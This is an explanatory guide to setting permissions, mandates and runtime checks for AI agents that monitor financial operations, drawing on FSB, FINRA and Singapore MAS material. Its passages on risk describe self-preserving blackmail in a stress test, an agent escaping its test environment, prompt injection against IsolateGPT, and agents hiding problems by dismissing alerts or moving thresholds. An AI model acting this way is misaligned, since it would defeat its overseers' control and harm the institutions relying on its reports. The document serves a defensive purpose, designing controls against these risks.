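# Setting permissions and escalation rules for AI agents that monitor financial operations

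## What monitoring agents do in finance and what can go wrong

Financial institutions employ people to keep watch over prices, over the investments they hold, over the outside firms that invest money for them, and over the paperwork that shows whether staff followed internal rules. Software has long done part of this work, mostly by comparing numbers with limits. Banks, asset managers and pension funds are now starting to give another part of it to monitoring agents. A monitoring agent is a language model with tools that repeatedly examines data or documents for a defined kind of problem and reports it. (A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to read and produce language. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is one.)

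Institutions want monitoring agents because much of the information they need is in written documents, such as contracts, letters to investors, minutes and local newspapers. Older software could store these documents but could do little with their meaning. A model flexible enough to work with them is also hard to predict, so the institution has to decide in advance what the agent may do on its own and which cases it must pass to a person.

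### The parts of an agent

An agent combines a model, some tools and the software around them. The model takes in text and produces text, and has no other powers. A tool is a function that does something for it, such as searching a document store, querying the database of holdings or sending a message. The surrounding software ties these together, and one run goes roughly as follows:

1. The software starts the run, at a fixed hour or when a new document arrives, and gives the model its instructions and the item to examine.
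2. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to fetch the contract with a certain investment firm.
3. The software decides whether to carry out the request. If it does, it adds the result to the text that the model works from.
4. The model requests something else or writes its conclusion. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat many times.
5. The software stores the conclusion and, if it describes a problem, sends it to a person.

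Step 3 matters most for setting permissions. The model only proposes an action and ordinary software carries it out, so an institution can put a permission check at this step. The check is software outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each proposed action.

A fixed alert rule is much simpler than a monitoring agent. "Report any bond whose price falls more than 5% in a day" has one input and one threshold, defines in advance exactly what counts as a problem, and gives the same answer every time. Greg Ruppert, an executive vice president of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, describes AI agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as systems that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". His description goes a little far for monitoring agents, since people write their instructions and put fixed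 rules around them. But nobody specifies the steps from the input to the report, so an agent can detect a problem that no one described in detail, and it can also work through the same documents differently tomorrow. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, warns in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that small changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly change a language model's output.

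So a fixed rule is usually the better choice where it can do the job, and agents are worth using for cases that a rule cannot express.

### Four monitoring jobs

A markets agent monitors prices, news and official announcements for anything that could affect the institution's investments. Each morning, for example, it could read the overnight announcements of every company whose bonds the institution owns and report any company that has postponed its annual accounts. Late accounts can come before bad news, and an alert based on price wouldn't trigger until the bond had fallen.

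A portfolio agent checks an institution's holdings against its internal limits. Suppose the institution caps exposure to any one company at 5% of assets. It holds 3% in one company's shares and 2.4% in bonds from that company's finance subsidiary, which has a different name. A rule that matches issuer names would count these as two separate positions, each within the limit. An agent that can look up the bonds' terms may find that the parent company guarantees them, add the two positions together and report a total exposure of 5.4%.

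External managers are firms that an institution hires to invest part of its money. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had 1,062 billion kroner, or 5% of its capital, with such firms at the end of 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*. The fund's staff carry out due diligence on them once a year. Between reviews, an agent could read each manager's quarterly letter on the day it arrives and look for signs that a portfolio manager named in the contract has left or stepped back. Letters tend to describe such changes in mild terms ("has moved to an advisory role"), so searching for the word "resigned" is not enough.

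The last job is monitoring governance exceptions, which are departures from an internal rule or approval process, such as an expired waiver or a missing sign-off. The choice between an agent and an automated rule is closest here. If the expiry date of every waiver sits in a database field, a one-line rule finds the expired ones and an agent only adds cost. But suppose a committee allowed a breach "until the new custodian is in place", and the custodian (the bank that holds the fund's securities) took over in March. The agent then has to connect the committee's minutes with the custodian's start date and report that the waiver has lapsed while the breach continues.

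### Two uses in practice

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the world's largest, at about $2.1 trillion. In 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management, the central bank arm that runs it, deployed language models to screen every company on its first day in the equity portfolio. The tools scan public information more widely than commercial data vendors usually do. If the model finds a risk around a key theme, it searches further and writes a summary. Unlike a keyword alert, the model's early findings affect what it looks for next. Within 24 hours of an investment, staff receive flags for possible links to problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud, and they always review the information before making an investment or risk decision. The fund finds the tools most useful for smaller companies in emerging markets, where only a small local-language newspaper may have covered a scandal.

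The screening uses Claude, according to TradeArabia. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning, said at a seminar in March 2026 that around half of its 700 employees write their own AI tools with Claude (Geo News, 2026). The tools' uses include monitoring the roughly 7,000 companies the fund owns shares in.

The fund reports that in "multiple instances" it sold an investment before the broader market reacted to the risk. In its account of the tools, it does not say how many instances there were, how many flags came to nothing, or how many companies passed the screen and later turned out badly. The claim is therefore good evidence that the tools sometimes find risks, but not of how often they miss them. The fund does publish results for its sustainability monitoring as a whole, people and software together, which give a sense of how rare serious cases are. In 2025, quarterly monitoring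 led staff to analyse 695 companies and to drop or avoid one. Daily monitoring of news about incidents and controversies led them to analyse 200 and to drop or avoid 18.

Kirkeberg expects the fund to let some agents make limited decisions in time, while people monitor them. People would then supervise a stream of decisions instead of judging each flag. The fund does not let agents make these decisions yet, because the tools still make errors, and officials gave no date for the change. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, told Reuters that the fund does not automate investment decisions, although it uses AI to analyse when to trade, which lowers its transaction costs.

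An FSB case study describes a large, unnamed bank whose AI systems already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, card and online payments and digital banking channels. In three months, the bank's engineers built an agent on top of these systems that looks for new fraud patterns, assesses their severity and drafts detection rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. According to the FSB, the agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses, which were more than a fifth lower in the first six months of the bank's 2026 financial year than a year earlier. That comparison cannot isolate the agent's effect, because fraud losses also depend on how hard criminals try and on the bank's other defences.

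In this design the agent produces a rule, which analysts can read, test on past transactions and withdraw. The risk is that a bad rule approved by the fraud team runs against the millions of payments the bank processes every day, whereas the Norwegian staff get only one company wrong when they misjudge a flag.

### The standing of the FSB's guidance

The fraud case comes from a draft that the FSB published as a consultation report on 10 June 2026, with comments open until 22 July. The draft contains 12 practices, four on how an institution governs AI overall and eight on how it manages a particular use of AI from the first risk assessment onward. The FSB calls them a menu and expects a small institution or a low-risk use to need fewer of them. The practices do not bind anyone or change local law, because under the FSB's charter its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. The FSB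 also does not intend them as an international standard.

An institution that ignores the FSB's sound practices breaks no rule, but it may well have to explain why. The FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior management to refer to the practices, and the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects them to influence how supervisors work.

The final report, which the FSB (2026) had planned as part of the United States' programme for the G20, appeared on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after feedback on the draft. It now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and it wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need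 to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the final report that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If that is right, approval given to an agent last year should not automatically carry over to its current version.

The FSB also dropped its June draft's suggestion to adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it instead tells firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is substantive. A new analyst assigned to check waivers will probably mention a missing signature she notices along the way, because she understands the purpose of the checks. Ruppert similarly notes that human employees have tacit knowledge that agents lack. An institution that gives an agent the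 same instructions it would give the analyst therefore leaves out what she would have understood without being told.

### FINRA's list of risks

Ruppert lists seven risks from FINRA's 2026 oversight report. FINRA adds no new legal requirements for these risks, and its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. The examples for monitoring agents in the right-hand column are illustrative and do not come from FINRA.

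| Risk | FINRA's concern | A monitoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts without human validation and approval | It emails an external manager about a rumour before any colleague has read its report |
| Scope and authority | The agent goes beyond what the user intended or authorised | It "corrects" an entry in the holdings database |
| Auditability and transparency | Multi-step reasoning makes an outcome hard to trace or explain | A reviewer cannot tell which of 40 documents led to a flag |
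| Data sensitivity | The agent stores, discloses or misuses sensitive information | It copies a pension member's medical details into a widely shared summary |
| Domain knowledge | A general-purpose agent lacks the knowledge for a specialised task | It treats an important contract clause as routine and reports nothing |
| Rewards and reinforcement | A badly designed reward steers the agent's decisions the wrong way | Developers reward it for avoiding false alarms, and it stops reporting doubtful cases |
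| General risks of generative AI | Bias, invented content and privacy problems remain | It reports a breach of a limit that does not exist |

### Unwanted actions and missed problems

Most of FINRA's entries concern an agent that does too much. A monitoring agent can also do harm by failing to report something it should.

Unwanted actions include sending a confidential file to the wrong person, changing a record or contacting a counterparty. CNA links regulators' current concern about such actions partly to an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But every action has to pass through the software around the agent, so the institution can stop it there and check the log afterwards.

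A missed problem leaves much less evidence. If the agent reads the manager's letter and reports nothing, its output looks exactly like the output for a harmless letter. Permission checks can't catch the omission because there is no action to block. Unless someone looks for the miss, the institution discovers it when the loss occurs. Long tasks add to the risk because, as the FSB notes, an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and can err in any of them. If each step is correct 99% of the time, even a 20-step task is free of error only about 82% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and no later step repairs an earlier one.

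Reducing one of the two dangers can also increase the other. If an institution cuts off the agent's access to the managers' contracts to prevent leaks, the agent can no longer tell when a departure breaches a contract.

Missed problems call for two measurements. The detection rate is the share of real problems that the agent escalates, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it escalates. Escalation means passing a case to a named person who has the authority to decide it and a deadline for doing so. Neither rate means much without the other, as another case in the FSB's draft shows. A regional bank used machine learning (a statistical model, not an agent) to identify small businesses likely to have trouble with their loans. In 2022 the model identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty with repayments, which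 is effectively a detection rate. The bank then worked with the borrowers it had identified, and the FSB credits this with keeping over 80% of them out of default. But the case study gives no false alarm rate, and that 80% may include borrowers who would not have defaulted anyway.

### The fictional pension fund

A fictional pension fund makes the trade-offs easier to calculate. It runs four monitoring agents, one each for markets, portfolios, external managers and governance exceptions. Together they examine 2,000 items a day, such as company announcements, positions, managers' letters and entries in the register of waivers. On a typical day, 10 items, or one in 200, need a person's attention.

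The fund has three reviewers. Each has six hours a day for this task, and a review takes 10 minutes, so the team can complete 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 reviews a day. Checking all 2,000 items by hand would take about 333 hours, so the fund would need 56 reviewers to finish in a day. Reviewing only the 10 items that matter would take 100 minutes, but the team doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because an agent that never reported anything would be right about 1,990 of 2,000 items (99.5%) while missing every real problem. Escalating everything would catch every problem but send reviewers more than 18 times as many cases as they have time for.

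The figures are deliberately round. Real problems come in clusters, especially when markets fall, and some cases take an afternoon to review. Reviewers also tend to trust automated output too readily, so a completed review is not always correct.

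## Writing down the agent's job and permissions

Before any of its four agents examines an item, the pension fund has to decide what the agent's job is and what it may access. The fund records these decisions in a mandate, a written statement of the agent's job, permissions, limits, owner and expiry date.

The mandate is separate from the prompt, the instructions that the model reads at the start of each run. It is for the engineers who set up the permission check, the reviewers who receive the agent's reports, and the auditors who check a year later whether the agent stayed within its job. A prohibition that exists only in the prompt offers weak protection. *Agents on the Org Chart* (Angelo Calvello, Institutional Investor, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, most chose harmful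 actions, including blackmail, and instructions not to do so did not reliably stop them. Anthropic built the scenarios to put models under stress, so the results are a poor guide to how a model will behave while it reads investment letters, but they are a good reason to enforce the mandate's limits in software outside the model.

Each mandate covers one use of a model. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the FSB's June draft, gives the example of a bank that uses a single model to draft internal research summaries, recommend credit decisions to an underwriter, and make payments. Because the possible harm differs between these uses, Certavixx wants institutions to set controls by the authority they give a system. If they go by technology labels, a team can escape the controls on "agents" by calling its system a "copilot". The fund writes four mandates, even if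 all four agents run on the same model.

### From a question to a short list of permissions

"Monitor our external managers" is not a usable job description, because nobody could tell from it which documents the agent should report or which data it needs. The fund writes the job as a question instead:

*Does this document show, or give good reason to suspect, that a person named in the manager's contract has left or stepped back, that control of the firm has changed, or that the manager is investing outside its written guidelines?*

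The wording defines what counts as a real problem, and the fund could not measure a detection rate without that definition. It also leaves some questions to others, such as whether the manager's returns justify its fees.

The fund then makes a first list of everything that might help answer the question: the managers' letters and notices, their contracts, a news feed the fund already buys, the holdings database, a web search tool and an email account. It notes which part of the question each entry helps answer, and it tries to do without as many entries as it can.

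This last step applies least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a survey of ways to protect data on shared computers, and said it should apply to every program and user. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and they added that it leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. They also argued that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. If the fund then forgets to list a permission the agent needs, the agent's request fails and someone notices. If the fund instead lists what the agent may *not* do, a forgotten entry gives the agent access that nobody intended, and probably nobody notices.

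Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to the programs of 1975. Engineers can usually tell from a program's code which files it will open. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the fund has to work out which permissions the agent needs from the question it is meant to answer, then test those permissions.

Three of the six entries should be removed. The agent doesn't need the holdings database to answer its question, since the portfolio agent checks positions. The web search tool would send the fund's queries to an outside company, and a query such as "has the founder of this firm resigned" would reveal what the fund is worried about. The agent doesn't need an email account because it can put its reports in the reviewers' queue.

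The agent still needs the contracts to tell whether a departure matters, but the fund lets it read only the clauses on key people, change of control and investment guidelines, not the fee schedules. The fund checks each removal of access by running the agent on past letters for which it knows the right answer. If the agent starts to miss problems, the fund has removed something the task needs.

Access can also be limited by step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an agent only the tool it needs for its current step. In the paper's example, an agent adds up a cost and then emails the result. During the addition it has a calculator but no email tool, so a hostile instruction it receives then cannot make it send anything. The paper also suggests assigning each agent a role that defines which actions it may take at any step.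 For the fund, limiting access by step means that an agent reading one manager's letter can open only that manager's contract.

The mandate also needs numerical limits. The fund allows the external-manager agent 15 tool requests per document, because errors build up over a long run. When the agent reaches the limit, the software has to stop the run and tell a person, because otherwise the agent could skip the rest of its documents without anyone noticing.

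A written list of permissions also helps staff monitor the agent once it is running. The FSB draft advises institutions to look for agents that query more databases than their task requires or open customer records too broadly. Staff can only recognise such behaviour if someone has written down what the task requires.

### A named owner and an expiry date

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter on the same draft, defines accountability as identifiable human ownership of the system, its approved use, its controls, and the material decisions or actions taken through it. The bank treats oversight separately, as the ways people monitor, challenge and intervene. An owner can therefore leave daily reviews to others and still remain accountable for the agent.

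Without a single owner, responsibility for an agent tends to be split among departments. Certavixx warns that departments such as model risk, cyber security, data and supplier management may each be responsible for part of an AI system, with none responsible for all of it. At the pension fund, the IT department would run the software, compliance would supply the rules and the external-manager team would read the reports. After a missed departure, each could reasonably say that its own part had worked.

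An agent's owner needs the authority to see its permissions, narrow them and switch it off. Calvello's essay opens with a fictional hedge fund whose organisation chart shows three AI agents, each reporting to a human, and cites a Boston Consulting Group study in which 33% of human resources and finance managers said their organisations had put agents on such charts. These charts do not show whether the human an agent reports to has that authority.

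The fund appoints its head of investment risk as the agent's owner, with a deputy for absences. The head of the external-manager team knows the managers best, but she also chose them, and a report that a manager has lost its founder reflects on her choice. The FSB draft recommends that staff who did not design or develop a system should monitor it after deployment, and the same reasoning applies to people whose work the agent examines.

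The mandate ends on a fixed date. Certavixx considers calendar reviews a poor method, because they come too late when a supplier changes its model overnight and too often when nothing has changed. It would reassess a system after events such as a new model, a new tool or permission, a change of purpose, or odd behaviour. That is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the event, and a scheduled review doesn't depend on that. The fund uses both, in line with the FSB draft, which describes reassessment at regular intervals and after particular events.

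The software cuts off the agent's access on the expiry date unless the owner has renewed the mandate. If it only sent a reminder, an old approval could stay in force for years. After the cut-off, the agent no longer finds problems, so the mandate has to state who will read the letters from the next morning.

### Six kinds of permission

Software suppliers often bundle permissions by system. A connection to an email account may let an agent read, send and delete messages, although it only needs to read them. JPMorgan Chase wants authorisation to depend on the action, the circumstances, whose authority the agent is using and the evidence for it, as well as on who may enter a system. For a monitoring agent, six kinds of action cover most cases:

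1. Read: fetch a document or a database entry.
2. Calculate: work out a figure from data the agent already has.
3. Write to its own log: record what it read, did and concluded.
4. Notify: send a case to a person.
5. Propose a change: draft a correction that a person can accept or reject.
6. Change another system: correct a holdings record, close a waiver or place an order.

An agent that can edit or delete old log entries can remove the evidence of its own mistakes, so the log should accept only new entries. Notifications take up reviewers' time. An agent that sends 108 doubtful cases uses up the team's review time that day for all four agents.

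Letting an agent propose changes is much safer than letting it make them, as long as someone examines each proposal. The bank whose agent drafts fraud rules relies on its analysts to approve every rule. But if a person accepts 100 proposals in 10 minutes, she has spent an average of six seconds on each, and the agent is in effect making the changes itself.

### Why read-only access can still do harm

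An agent that can only read and report cannot move money or alter a record, but giving it access to everything is still risky. The FSB draft warns against judging an agent by the importance of its task alone, because one with a minor task may still have access to a large amount of sensitive data.

Financial institutions have particular reason to be careful because they often hold material non-public information, meaning facts that would move a price if investors knew them. Trading on such facts is illegal in most markets, so these institutions set up information barriers, which are rules and access controls that keep the facts from people who trade.

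Suppose the pension fund has lent money privately to a company and also owns its shares. The lending team receives the company's confidential monthly accounts, which the share-trading desk must not see. An agent with access to both the accounts and the share portfolio reads that the company is about to break the terms of its loan. It then messages the desk, "Consider reviewing this position." The desk now knows that something is wrong, even though the agent shared no confidential documents or figures. Moving the company to the top of the desk's watchlist without explanation could have the same effect. If the desk sells the shares the next day for unrelated reasons, the fund will struggle to prove that the reasons were unrelated.

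Limiting each run's output to people who may see every document the run read prevents this. If A(d) is the set of people who may see document d, the output of a run that reads documents d1 to dn may go only to people in A(d1) ∩ A(d2) ∩ … ∩ A(dn). For example, if four lenders and two compliance officers may see the company's accounts, and six traders and the same two compliance officers may see the desk's plans, an agent that has read both may report only to the two compliance officers.

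The more data an agent can access, the fewer people can properly receive its reports, and an agent that reads everything may have nobody to report to. Anything it remembers from earlier runs also counts as access. Using separate agents with separate memories is usually simpler.

Reading a document can also leave traces outside the institution, as using the web search tool would. An external manager that runs an online document room can see which files the fund's agent opened and when. A hostile author may also put text in a document to make the agent disclose what it has read elsewhere, which is another reason to limit what the agent can read.

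### Three permissions that can hide a problem

An agent that can dismiss an alert, change a threshold or choose who receives a report can hide a real problem without moving any money. These permissions look administrative, and most lists of dangerous actions leave them out.

Dismissal is the most tempting of these permissions to grant because it saves reviewers the most time. Suppose the fund let its agents close cases they considered harmless, and they wrongly closed 5% of the 10 real problems that arise each day. The fund would miss one real problem every two days on average, or about 125 in a year of 250 working days. The queue would be shorter and the false alarm rate lower, so the change would look like an improvement to reviewers. The fund withholds this permission at first and would need evidence from live use before granting it.

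An agent can also dismiss cases without having a dismiss function. If it ranks 150 cases by urgency and the team completes 108, nobody reads the last 42. If those cases then drop out of the queue overnight, the agent has in effect dismissed them by ranking them low. The fund therefore carries them over to the next day and counts them.

Changing a threshold does wider damage than closing a case because it affects every later case. For example, the limit of 5% of assets in any one company has a warning at 4.5%. If an agent moves the warning to 4.9%, a position can grow from 4.6% to 4.85% over several weeks without anyone being warned. Changes to a list of companies to ignore, the number of days over which a rule measures a price fall, or an instruction to merge "duplicate" alerts can have the same effect. An agent under pressure to produce fewer false alarms could do so by changing any of these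 settings, so the mandate should treat them all as thresholds.

A correct report may be overlooked if it goes to the wrong person. The agent may detect that a manager has lost its founder and send the case to the colleague who hired the manager, or to someone on leave until the end of the month. It may also send the case to too many people and breach an information barrier. The fund therefore keeps a fixed list that assigns each type of case to a person and a deputy. The agent chooses only the type, but it can still misdirect a case by choosing the wrong one, such as filing a change of control under "routine staff news". To limit this risk, the fund uses only a few types and gives serious ones the same recipient.

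### What ordinary code should check

Numerical limits belong in ordinary code, which costs almost nothing to run and which an auditor can verify in minutes. The FSB draft notes that a simpler, cheaper and more explainable system may still meet the need, and describes a large bank that found this through testing. The bank had expected a new machine learning model for its trading business to beat its existing model, which did not use AI. The new model did not consistently do so, was no more stable, and had been trained on data that did not represent the data it would meet in use. The bank postponed it and kept the old one. That case did not involve a language model, but a language model should also have to prove better than a simpler system before a firm chooses it.

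Checking compliance with written guidelines requires a language model or a person. A contract may require a manager to invest "predominantly in companies of sound financial standing", and the manager's letter may mention "an opportunistic position in a retailer that is renegotiating its debts". The two passages share no keyword or number that a simple rule could match. A model can flag the conflict for a person, who then judges whether one such position matters.

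Many checks need both a model and code. In the earlier example of a hidden breach of the 5% limit, a model finds the parent company's guarantee in the subsidiary's bond terms. Once a person has confirmed the guarantee, the fund stores the link between the two companies, and code adds their positions every day. If the model had to find the guarantee again each morning and succeeded 98% of the time, it would miss the breach on about five days in a working year. A stored link can also be wrong, but someone can correct it in one place.

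### Sorting actions by their consequences

Least privilege removes the actions an agent never needs. EFR, a forum of European banks and insurers, adds human approval for needed actions that could do serious harm. An institution then has to decide which actions need approval.

The FSB draft suggests that institutions define which actions agents may never take and which need human approval at certain points. Actions would need approval if they are high-risk or fall outside the scope that people originally set. Financial transactions above a certain amount would need one or two approvals. The draft also suggests not giving agents access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment.

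JPMorgan Chase sorts actions by their consequences, reversibility, sensitivity, and effect outside the firm. Depending on the risk, the bank may prohibit an action, require one or two approvals, or require "additional controls", which it does not specify. Neither document defines a class of actions that need no approval, but both imply one, since neither requires approval for everything.

| Class | FSB draft | JPMorgan Chase | The pension fund's choice |
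|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Actions the institution rules out | Actions the firm rules out | Placing orders, moving money, contacting anyone outside the fund, editing the log |
| Two approvals | An option for transactions above a set value | An option for higher-risk actions | Changing a threshold or the list of recipients |
| One approval | High-risk actions, steps outside the original scope, transactions above a set value | An option for higher-risk actions | Correcting a record, closing an alert |
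| Free | Not named | Not named | Reading listed sources, calculating, adding to the log, sending a case to the queue |

The FSB's and JPMorgan Chase's criteria differ in how much they help to classify a monitoring agent's actions. Suppose an agent is about to email an external manager about a rumour. The email has no transaction value, so the FSB's value criterion does not apply, and the institution has to decide for itself whether the action is high-risk. Under JPMorgan Chase's criteria, the email is clearly high-risk because nobody can recall it and it reaches someone outside the firm.

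Dismissing an alert is a harder case for both. The action is internal, moves no money and may be within the agent's scope. A reviewer can easily reverse it by reopening the case, but only if she knows about the dismissal. Reversibility protects an institution only when someone is likely to discover the mistake in time, so the fund asks how it would find out if the agent got each action wrong. It would probably discover a wrongly dismissed alert from the resulting loss, so a person has to approve each dismissal.

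Requiring two approvals protects less when the approvers don't judge independently. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the idea to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys held by different people. If each approver wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests, 1% get through when they judge independently, but 10% get through when the second simply trusts the first. JPMorgan Chase notes that human review has practical limits and recommends preventive controls alongside it. The bank is still building the framework described in its letter, so the letter includes no results on how well the sorting works.

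Certavixx raises a different objection, that because the FSB's practices are a menu, an institution might assume strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. It would not let other strengths offset a few defects: unrestricted access to customers' money, unlimited use of tools, no unalterable record, and an untested emergency stop. The fund applies the same reasoning to its prohibited class, so it would not let a monitoring agent place orders however good its detection rate.

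### The fund's four agents

The fund can now set out the permissions of all four agents. Most of the differences lie in what they may read.

| Permission | Markets | Portfolios | External managers | Governance exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Prices, licensed news, public announcements, names of companies held | Holdings, loan amounts, bond terms, internal limits | Managers' letters and notices, licensed news about them, three types of contract clause | Waiver register, sign-off records, most committee minutes, suppliers' start dates |
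| Calculate | Price changes | Total exposure, in fixed code | Days between dates | Days past expiry |
| Write to its own log | New entries only | New entries only | New entries only | New entries only |
| Notify | Review queue | Review queue | Review queue | Review queue |
| Propose a change | Nothing | A link between two company names | A correction to the register of key people | Marking a waiver as lapsed |
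| Change another system | No | No | No | No |
| Dismiss alerts, change thresholds or choose recipients | No | No | No | No |

Some entries split data that the fund used to keep together. The markets agent sees which companies the fund owns but not how much of each, because it needs only the names to select announcements. The portfolio agent needs the size of each private loan to calculate total exposure, but not the borrower's confidential accounts. The governance agent cannot read the credit committee's minutes, which discuss those accounts, so a compliance officer checks that committee's waivers by hand.

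### The external-manager agent's mandate

In its comments on the FSB draft, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company says an institution's evidence on a high-risk system might include the system's defined use and boundary, the model and prompt versions, the data sources and tools, the permissions, the memory, and the points where a person must give approval. The fund uses similar headings. The names, dates and figures below are fictional.

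1. Question: Does this document show, or give good reason to suspect, that a person named in the manager's contract has left or stepped back, that control of the firm has changed, or that the manager is investing outside its written guidelines?
2. Outside the job: The agent does not assess returns or fees, check numerical limits, or recommend hiring or dismissing a manager.
3. Reading: The agent may read letters and notices from the fund's 40 external managers and items about them in the licensed news feed. For the manager concerned, it may also read the contract clauses on key people, change of control and investment guidelines.
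4. Closed sources: The agent has no access to fee schedules, holdings, trading plans, private loan files, pension members' data or the open web.
5. Calculating: The agent may count the days between dates.
6. Log and memory: The agent adds an entry for every document, including those it considers harmless. It cannot edit or delete entries. It may consult the same manager's last four letters and keeps no other memory between documents.
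7. Notifying: The agent may place a case in the review queue and choose its type. The software selects the recipient from the fund's fixed list.
8. Proposing: The agent may propose corrections to the register of key people. An operations analyst accepts or rejects each one.
9. Prohibited actions: The agent may not dismiss alerts, change thresholds, choose recipients, contact anyone outside the fund, change another system or start another agent.
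10. Hard triggers (conditions that always cause escalation, whatever the model's own assessment): The software escalates every formal notice of a key person's departure or a change of control, and every document that the agent cannot read in full.
11. Limits: The agent may examine 200 documents a day and make 15 tool requests per document. At either limit the software stops the work concerned and sends the owner a list of unfinished documents.
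12. Version: The mandate applies only to the model, prompt and tools that the fund tested in December 2026.
13. Owner: Helen Marsh, head of investment risk, answers for the agent. Peter Dunn is her deputy. Either may stop the agent at any time, without giving a reason.
14. Changes: Any new data source, tool or permission needs the approval of both the owner and the head of compliance.
15. Expiry: The mandate runs from 4 January to 30 June 2027. The software then cuts off the agent's access unless the owner has renewed the mandate. It does so earlier if anyone changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the question without approval.
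16. Fallback: If the agent stops for any reason, two analysts on the external-manager team read all incoming letters from the next working day.

Denying the agent access to the open web is the most debatable of these choices. The pension fund's licensed feed may not carry the small local newspapers that are useful to Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The pension fund accepts this gap because it mostly wants to know about events that managers must report under their contracts. If a manager conceals a departure, the agent will probably miss it until the feed reports it. The owner can reconsider at renewal, when she will have six months of cases and can check how many the press reported first.

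## Enforcing the permissions while the agent runs

The fund's engineers have to build the permission check that enforces the written mandate, because the mandate can't block an action by itself. A developer in a hurry may paste the mandate's prohibitions into the prompt instead, and many seem to do so. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of instruction files for AI agents in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software.

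### Why a prompt is not a boundary

A model's output depends on its instructions and everything else in its input. The instruction "Never change a threshold" makes such a change less likely, but the model can still propose one if it misjudges the situation or mistakes a sentence in a document for a newer instruction. The instruction may also disappear when a run grows too long for the model to process at once and the surrounding software condenses the earlier text. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this condensing preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average.

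Asking a second language model to approve each action helps less than it seems to, because that model also reads text an attacker may have written. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked a defence called IsolateGPT. In IsolateGPT, one language model plans the work and the system flags any tool use outside the plan. When they planted instructions in reference documents the planning model consulted, 43–55% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. A check written in ordinary code avoids this weakness because it compares a tool's name and inputs with fixed rules and does not interpret prose.

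The check also needs protection from the agent. If both run on the same machine and the agent can write files there, it may be able to change the rules. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the check on a separate machine for this reason. The pension fund does the same and keeps its database passwords on that machine, so an agent can reach a database only through the check.

Buying a standard agent framework is not enough to enforce the permissions. According to an audit that Shah and Kathrotia cite, three such frameworks all controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the inputs to those tools by default. Without that check, an agent allowed to use the "read document" tool for one manager's letter can use it for any document the tool can open.

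### One action through Singapore's framework

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for such checks with financial institutions and technology companies. The design, set out in the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes this as a move from static oversight of models to controls at the point where a system acts.

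Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes SAFR as a framework developed by industry under an MAS initiative called BuildFin.ai. SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) adds that it neither sets supervisory expectations nor anticipates future ones. An institution can therefore borrow the parts it finds useful.

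Those parts include an agent identity, a controls repository, a disposition engine and an audit log, and the engine chooses among four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets the framework out for financial institutions. The pension fund builds its own version. Suppose the external-manager agent reads that a portfolio manager "has moved to an advisory role" and proposes to correct the register of key people. The proposal then passes through these steps:

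1. The agent submits the proposed correction with a credential that identifies the agent and the run.
2. The check verifies the credential and fetches that agent's rules from the controls repository, a store of rules that software can apply. One rule allows the agent to propose corrections to this register, subject to a person's approval.
3. The disposition engine compares the proposal with the rules and returns "escalate".
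4. The software holds the correction and sends it to an operations analyst. If she accepts it, the software changes the register.
5. The audit log receives an entry for the proposal, the rule, the outcome and the analyst's decision.

The fund has to define each outcome exactly in its software. "Auto-execute" means the action goes ahead without further attention. "Observe" means the action goes ahead at once and is also added to a list, and the agent's owner inspects a sample of that list every week. The fund uses "observe" only for actions it can undo, because the action has already happened by the time the owner sees it.

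### Whose authority the agent uses

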